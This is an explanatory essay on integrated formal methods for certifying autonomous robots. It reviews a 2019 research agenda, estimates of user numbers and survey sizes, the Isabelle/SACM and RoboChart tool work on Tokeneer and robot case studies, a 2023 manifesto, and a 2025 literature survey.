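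Even a working prover has to be part of a tool that engineers are willing to use. Suppose a program contains 25 errors and a checking tool issues 100 warnings, of which 20 are right. The tool has found 80% of the errors, but four out of five warnings waste developers' time, so developers soon stop reading them. Other tools keep the warnings manageable by searching only up to some limit, so they may miss critical errors. Threat 5 is that universities and tool vendors struggle to produce tools that are adequate, work with other tools and can be maintained. The paper proposes better education and "strong incentives", but gives little detail on who would pay for the maintenance.

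### Counting the users

Better surveys would need an idea of how many people use formal methods, and in 2019 nobody knew. Gleirscher and colleagues made a rough estimate for embedded software, the kind that controls machines. They started from 360,000 developers worldwide and assumed that 20% work in quality assurance, which gives 72,000. About 35% of projects use formal inspection, in which a group of engineers goes through code or documents with a checklist, and "formal" refers only to the procedure. In commercial software as a whole, they estimated that nearly five projects use formal inspection for every one that uses formal methods. So they took a fifth of the inspectors:

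72,000 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 5,040 regular users.

The last step is the weakest because it applies a ratio from all commercial software to embedded systems, where formal methods may be more common. The estimate also leaves out designers who use formal methods but do not work in quality assurance. The authors claim only that the order of magnitude is realistic.

They then calculated how many of these people a survey would have to reach. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of users hold some opinion, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points either way and 95% confidence. For a very large population, the standard formula gives

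1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.07² = 196.

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.5 is the share that is hardest to estimate. In a small population each answer covers a larger part of the whole, so slightly fewer are enough:

196 ÷ (1 + 195 ÷ 5,040) ≈ 189.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler's 216 responses exceed both numbers. However, the formula assumes that every user has the same chance of being in the sample, whereas their respondents volunteered. A larger sample of volunteers would not solve this problem.

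### The research agenda

H6 (no change of procedure without compelling evidence) and H7 (cost-effectiveness) set the terms for future research. H6 also holds that integrated formal methods can bring benefits in the short term, and it expects researchers and companies to gather the evidence together. The article's fifteen research questions, Q1 to Q15, fall into six groups:

| Theme | Questions |
|---|---|
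| Accidents and errors | How many accidents are related to computers, and what would this mean for robots (Q1)? Do formal methods find more severe errors (Q2), and find them earlier (Q3)? Why would such errors be a compelling argument for the methods (Q4)? |
| Benefits and measurement | What other benefits are there (Q5)? How should researchers measure effectiveness, and how can tools work at scale (Q6)? Does it pay to verify ready-made components (Q7)? How can empirical research demonstrate what the methods can do (Q15)? |
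| Obstacles | Which hurdles stand in the way (Q8), and how would anyone know that they had gone (Q9)? |
| Combination | How can formal methods work together (Q10), and how can they work with informal ones (Q13)? |
| Machine learning | How can formal methods help to assure systems that include learned components, such as a car's computer vision (Q11)? |
| Assurance cases | How can formal methods support certification (Q12), and how should engineers present formal evidence (Q14)? |

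Q11 is hard to answer because a proof about a vision system has no obvious specification to start from. An engineer can write down that a robot must not start an inspection with less than 50 units of charge, but nobody can write down in the same way which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest extracting a simpler, verifiable description of what a learned component does. They acknowledge that this is not always possible, and ask how far such a description could replace the original component.

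For Q2 and Q3 they repeat Jones and Bonsignour's recommendation to compare twenty similar projects, ten with formal methods and ten without. This would produce evidence of level 5 or better, and the longer-term goal is level 2. The trial would be much better than anecdotes, but it could miss a moderate benefit. If the number of serious errors in similar projects has a standard deviation of about ten, formal methods would have to prevent around thirteen per project for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would also have to assign the projects at random, because teams that choose formal methods may already be better.

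Gleirscher and colleagues also describe practical obstacles, which they group under Threat 3. Few formal methods researchers want to work on industrial problems or can do so, companies protect their data, and funding often ends with a doctoral project. Early disappointments have also left practitioners with what they call "exaggerated" scepticism. They propose regulation as an incentive, continuous funding and a shared repository of case studies. But calling the scepticism exaggerated is hard to reconcile with their own review, since an engineer who declines to adopt a method because the evidence for it is weak is following the advice in H6.

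The same difficulty affects H3, the claim that assured autonomy requires integrated formal methods. Evidence too weak to justify changing a company's procedures is also too weak to establish that every other approach will fail. A trial could not have settled the matter in 2019 either, because according to H4 the necessary integration was not yet possible, so there was no complete method to use in the ten projects.

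Specialists were divided on a similar question. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, asked 130 leading experts whether people can design trustworthy systems without formal methods. About 62% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", and 38% answered "probably" or "definitely". Some of the disagreement was about wording, since experts who had simple systems in mind were more likely to say yes. Even so, more than a third of these experts did not consider formal methods indispensable, though they had good reason to favour them. The question was also about formal methods in general, not integrated ones.

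## How has later work on robot assurance taken up the article?

The article's most direct continuation is a series of tools that connect formal verification to assurance cases. Foster worked on all of them, and Gleirscher worked on the first.

Outside this group, Luckcuck's *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites the article as background. It cites both the article and the 2018 paper by Farrell and colleagues to support the statement that robotics has "significant scope" for integrated approaches because robots combine components from many disciplines.

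Luckcuck's approach is more piecemeal than a common semantics, with five "recipes" that each address one aspect of an autonomous system. In the first, a program with explicit rules makes the important decisions, so that a model checker can examine them. One team did this for a pilotless aircraft and checked its decisions against the British Rules of the Air. Another recipe adds a "governor" to a machine-learning component, such as an image classifier, to monitor its outputs and stop unsafe ones from reaching the rest of the system.

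The governor partly answers the article's question about learned components (Q11) without requiring any proof about the classifier. But it can only stop outputs that are recognisably wrong. It would miss a pedestrian labelled as a lamp post, because the label itself looks normal.

### Putting the argument and the proof in one file

In *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020), Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues cite the article for three points: engineers need integrated methods to trace the effects of a change across formal and informal documents, benchmarks allow objective analysis of assurance techniques, and the long-term goal is a framework that uses several formal methods to support the certification of autonomous robots.

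Their tool, Isabelle/SACM, places an assurance case inside the proof assistant Isabelle, using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel that Woodcock had recommended. An engineer writes the case as a text file with commands such as Claim, Inference and Evidence. The claims are in ordinary English but can link to theorems, definitions and other claims, and Isabelle checks the links as the engineer types. For the factory arm, the claim about the controller would link to the theorem that the arm never chooses Move when a hand is in reach. If someone changed the controller and the proof failed, Isabelle would report an error at the theorem and at everything that refers to it.

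Isabelle can confirm that a claim has evidence of the right type, but a person has to judge whether the evidence is good enough and the argument convincing. Foster and colleagues kept the claims outside Isabelle's logic so that the case could contain informal reasoning.

The case study is Tokeneer, a system that guards the door of a secure room and has long been a benchmark for formal methods. To unlock the door, a visitor presents a card, gives a fingerprint if necessary and removes the card. Praxis High Integrity Systems had specified the system in Z, with six security requirements. Foster and colleagues translated the specification into Isabelle, with 60 state variables and 38 main operations, and proved that it meets three of the six requirements.

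The hardest of the three requirements is, roughly, that the door unlocks only for someone who is entitled to enter. To prove it, they first worked backwards from the unlocked door to calculate the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition on the starting state that guarantees a given result. For an ordinary visitor, the condition is that the system has approved the entry and the visitor has removed the card. This doesn't include a fingerprint match, so they also proved an invariant, a statement that remains true after every operation. The invariant is that whenever the system has approved an entry and is waiting for the visitor to remove the card, it has either a matching fingerprint or a valid certificate that replaces one. The requirement follows from these two results and a separate argument for guards, who may override the lock.

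The original specification lacked this invariant. The developers had known that some invariants were missing but decided that adding them would take too long. Foster and colleagues were able to add the invariant more than fifteen years later, partly because automated proof had improved.

They had less success with the requirement that the door unlocks automatically only around the time the visitor is allowed in. The original formal version refers to an operation during which the system's internal clock stands still, so a statement about the passage of time can be trivially true. A proof of it would be valid but worthless as evidence. So it matters that their assurance case lists the match between each formal requirement and its English original as an assumption for people to review.

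Tokeneer is not a robot, and the proofs use a single formal method, so the case study helps more with the article's questions about certification and formal evidence (Q12 and Q14) than with its question about how formal methods can work together (Q10).

Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, apply similar ideas to an autonomous underwater vehicle. Their tool can call Isabelle to supply evidence for an assurance case, and it identifies which parts of the case are affected when an engineering document changes. This is close to the safety "diff" that Woodcock proposed in 2019. They also want the case to remain in use after certification, when a program would re-evaluate it using data from the working robot.

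### From a requirement to a piece of evidence

Wei and colleagues model the vehicle's safety controller in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot control software. RoboChart is based on a subset of UML's state machines with a formal semantics, and adds clocks and probabilistic choices. A RoboChart model represents the robot's hardware only by the variables, operations and events that the software can use, such as an event for "obstacle detected". A program called RoboTool translates the diagram into CSP for the model checker FDR, and into the input language of PRISM. Another translation produces a version for Isabelle. Engineers can therefore keep drawing state diagrams, which Woodcock had criticised for lacking a formal semantics, and still produce models that a tool can verify.

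In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) build on RoboChart. They cite the 2019 article for the long-recognised need to combine formal methods, then address the resulting practical problem of sending each requirement to a suitable tool and putting the result in the right place in the assurance case.

One of their examples is a painting robot that uses high voltage to charge the paint particles. A spark could start a fire, so the controller must set the target voltage to zero when the robot's 24-volt power supply is switched off. The process has four steps:

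1. An engineer enters the requirement in Kapture, a commercial requirements tool, by filling in a template: when the event "power off" occurs, the event "target voltage zero" shall also be seen.
2. A program turns the completed template into a formal assertion in CSP.
3. RoboTool translates the RoboChart model into CSP, and FDR compares the model with the assertion.
4. A second program reads FDR's report and puts the result into the assurance case, replacing any older evidence for the same claim.

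If the engineer chooses a template for probabilities, the requirement goes to PRISM instead. The engineer can use all nine requirement templates without knowing CSP or PRISM's language.

The formal assertion is weaker than the English sentence. It allows any events until the power goes off, and then only further "power off" events until the controller sets the target voltage to zero, after which the rule starts again. FDR searches the model for a sequence of events that the assertion forbids. A controller that did nothing after the power went off would produce no such sequence, so it would pass without setting the voltage to zero. The factory arm that never leaves Rest satisfies its safety rule in the same way.

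Yan and colleagues state that this kind of check covers only safety properties, and they plan to add stricter comparisons. Their deadline template already avoids this limitation, because its assertion doesn't let time run past the deadline until the required event has happened, but none of their four case studies uses the template.

| Robot | Tool | What the tool checked | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
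| Mail delivery robot | PRISM | The risk of running out of power, the average number of moves before that, and whether the robot can avoid getting stuck | 3 |
| Painting robot | FDR | Whether the voltage follows its target and goes to zero without power, and whether the controller can reach normal operation | 4 |
| Underwater vehicle | Isabelle | Whether the safety controller can deadlock, meaning that it can take no further step | 1 |
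| Robot that unscrews laptop screens | FDR | Whether the software answers requests for images, and whether its planning part can start work, deadlock or get caught in an endless internal loop | 4 |

The underwater vehicle example is the best reason for having more than one tool. Its model contains real numbers, which FDR cannot handle directly, but Isabelle proved automatically that the safety controller cannot deadlock. Freedom from deadlock is necessary for preventing collisions but far from sufficient.

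The mail robot example shows why the choice of requirements matters. The robot moves at random between eight offices and a charging station, and the main claim is that it delivers the mail. PRISM confirmed that, for each office, the probability of running out of power there is below 0.5, but the eight probabilities could still add up to 1. The second requirement is that the robot makes more than eight moves on average before its battery is empty, and the third is that at least one possible course of events never leaves it stuck. A robot that was practically certain to strand itself eventually could meet all three. The example is a course exercise, not a real safety case, but automation would make it just as easy to produce evidence for weak requirements in a real one.

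This seems only partly to be integration in the article's sense. All three tools work from the same diagram, so an engineer doesn't have to keep separate models consistent by hand, which was the concern of hypothesis H5. But each check uses one tool, and no argument in the case studies depends on combining a result from PRISM with one from Isabelle. Yan and colleagues also assume RoboChart's semantics without evaluating it. The models describe software, so an argument that depends on the equations of motion or the behaviour of a cold battery needs another source for them.

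### How much time the automation saves

The two new programs, which generate the assertions and insert the evidence, together took less than 0.7 seconds in every case study. This time excludes the verification itself. For the mail robot's first requirement, PRISM ran once for each office and needed about 40 seconds each time, or five and a half minutes in total. The time also excludes manual work, which for Isabelle includes adding the result to the assurance case, because Yan and colleagues have not yet automated that step.

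They estimate that filling in a template takes 5 to 10 minutes per requirement. This saves an engineer 3 to 10 minutes for each assertion they no longer write by hand, and 1 to 2 minutes for each claim they no longer update manually. If each requirement has one assertion and one claim, the saving is 4 to 12 minutes. The first time, an engineer who already knows CSP could therefore lose up to 6 minutes per requirement or gain up to 7.

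Later rounds look better because the completed templates remain usable when only the software changes. But assertions written by hand would often remain usable too, so the reliable saving is the 1 to 2 minutes per claim, or half an hour to an hour for thirty claims after each change. It may matter more that engineers who could not have written the CSP can now produce an assertion, and that outdated evidence is less likely to stay in the case through oversight.

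The estimates come from the developers' experience. They had no control group doing the same work by hand, and the four case studies contain only twelve assertions. The largest diagram has 25 states, although even a small diagram can produce a large verification problem. The mail robot's diagram has eight states, which become 643,972 once PRISM includes details such as position and battery charge. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the models are small and plan to try larger ones. Their study shows that the process works, but it doesn't provide the demonstration of cost-effectiveness called for in hypothesis H7.

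### The 2023 manifesto

Gleirscher and Woodcock had meanwhile returned to why engineers use formal methods so little. In *A manifesto for applicable formal methods*, Gleirscher, van de Pol and Woodcock (2023) report that companies such as Amazon Web Services, Meta and Microsoft have found important bugs with these methods. They add that the methods are less common than expected in safety-critical fields, where they should have the greatest potential, except in railways. Their "provisional diagnosis" is that formal methods still don't seem applicable enough, or ready for their intended use.

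The paper considers another explanation, that modern programming languages and tools already prevent many of the errors formal methods were meant to catch. This would also help answer Hoare's question about how software became reliable without proof. But the paper argues that systems have since become far more complex and have brought new kinds of error.

The manifesto sets out ten principles for formal methods. A method should have a clear scope, step-by-step guidance, integration with other methods, understandable results, automation, the ability to handle systems of realistic size, and a strategy for teaching it. The last three principles require evidence that the method is effective, evidence that it is efficient, and a credible demonstration that it can be applied. Gleirscher and colleagues don't expect any method to satisfy all ten at once.

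Integration in the 2019 article mainly meant relating formal methods to one another. In the manifesto's examples, it means fitting a formal method into work that engineers already do, such as drawing state charts, programming in Java or following a development process like Scrum. RoboChart and the Kapture templates do this well because they hide most of the formal notation, although they do little to combine results from different tools.

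The manifesto also proposes that a method is worth using if either its expected benefit justifies its cost or the expected cost of doing without it would be unacceptable. The second test suits robots that work near people, because a serious accident could cost far more than verification. But to apply it, a company would need evidence of how many accidents the method is likely to prevent, which Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock could not find for their 2019 article.

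### Has the field moved towards combined methods?

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) is a survey from outside the York group, although Anisi has also published with Woodcock on an agricultural robot. It cites the manifesto and the 2018 paper by Farrell and colleagues, but not the 2019 article. The survey covers 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that apply formal methods to autonomous robots, selected from 20,764 search results. Model checking appears in 130 of these papers, runtime verification in 24 and theorem proving in 18.

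Azaiez and colleagues found that 31 papers, or 17%, combined different formal approaches, compared with 13% in the earlier survey by Luckcuck and colleagues. The increase is weak evidence of a move in the direction that Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock hoped for. Azaiez and colleagues warn that the surveys are hard to compare, because theirs used broader search terms and more sources. The new survey also includes all the years that the earlier one covered.

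The numbers are also small. If the eight integrated papers in the earlier survey made up its 13%, it covered about sixty papers. Even if both surveys were random samples, the difference of four percentage points would have a margin of error of about ten points.

The 17% figure may also be too low, because Azaiez and colleagues did not search the database of Springer, which publishes the proceedings of the Integrated Formal Methods conference. Papers from that conference could enter the survey only through Google Scholar, where the export tool stopped at 999 results. On the other hand, some of the 31 papers used separate methods for separate components or phases of development, which may not meet the article's stricter definition of integration.

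The survey is more informative about machine learning, with 31 papers applying formal methods to at least one learned component. The yearly number of such papers has been rising since 2018 but was still at most six in 2024. Formal control synthesis, which automatically derives a robot's controller from a formal description of its task, was considerably more common in these papers than in the others. Azaiez and colleagues see this as a sign that robots increasingly rely on learned components for navigation and control, where a wrong output can lead directly to a wrong movement.
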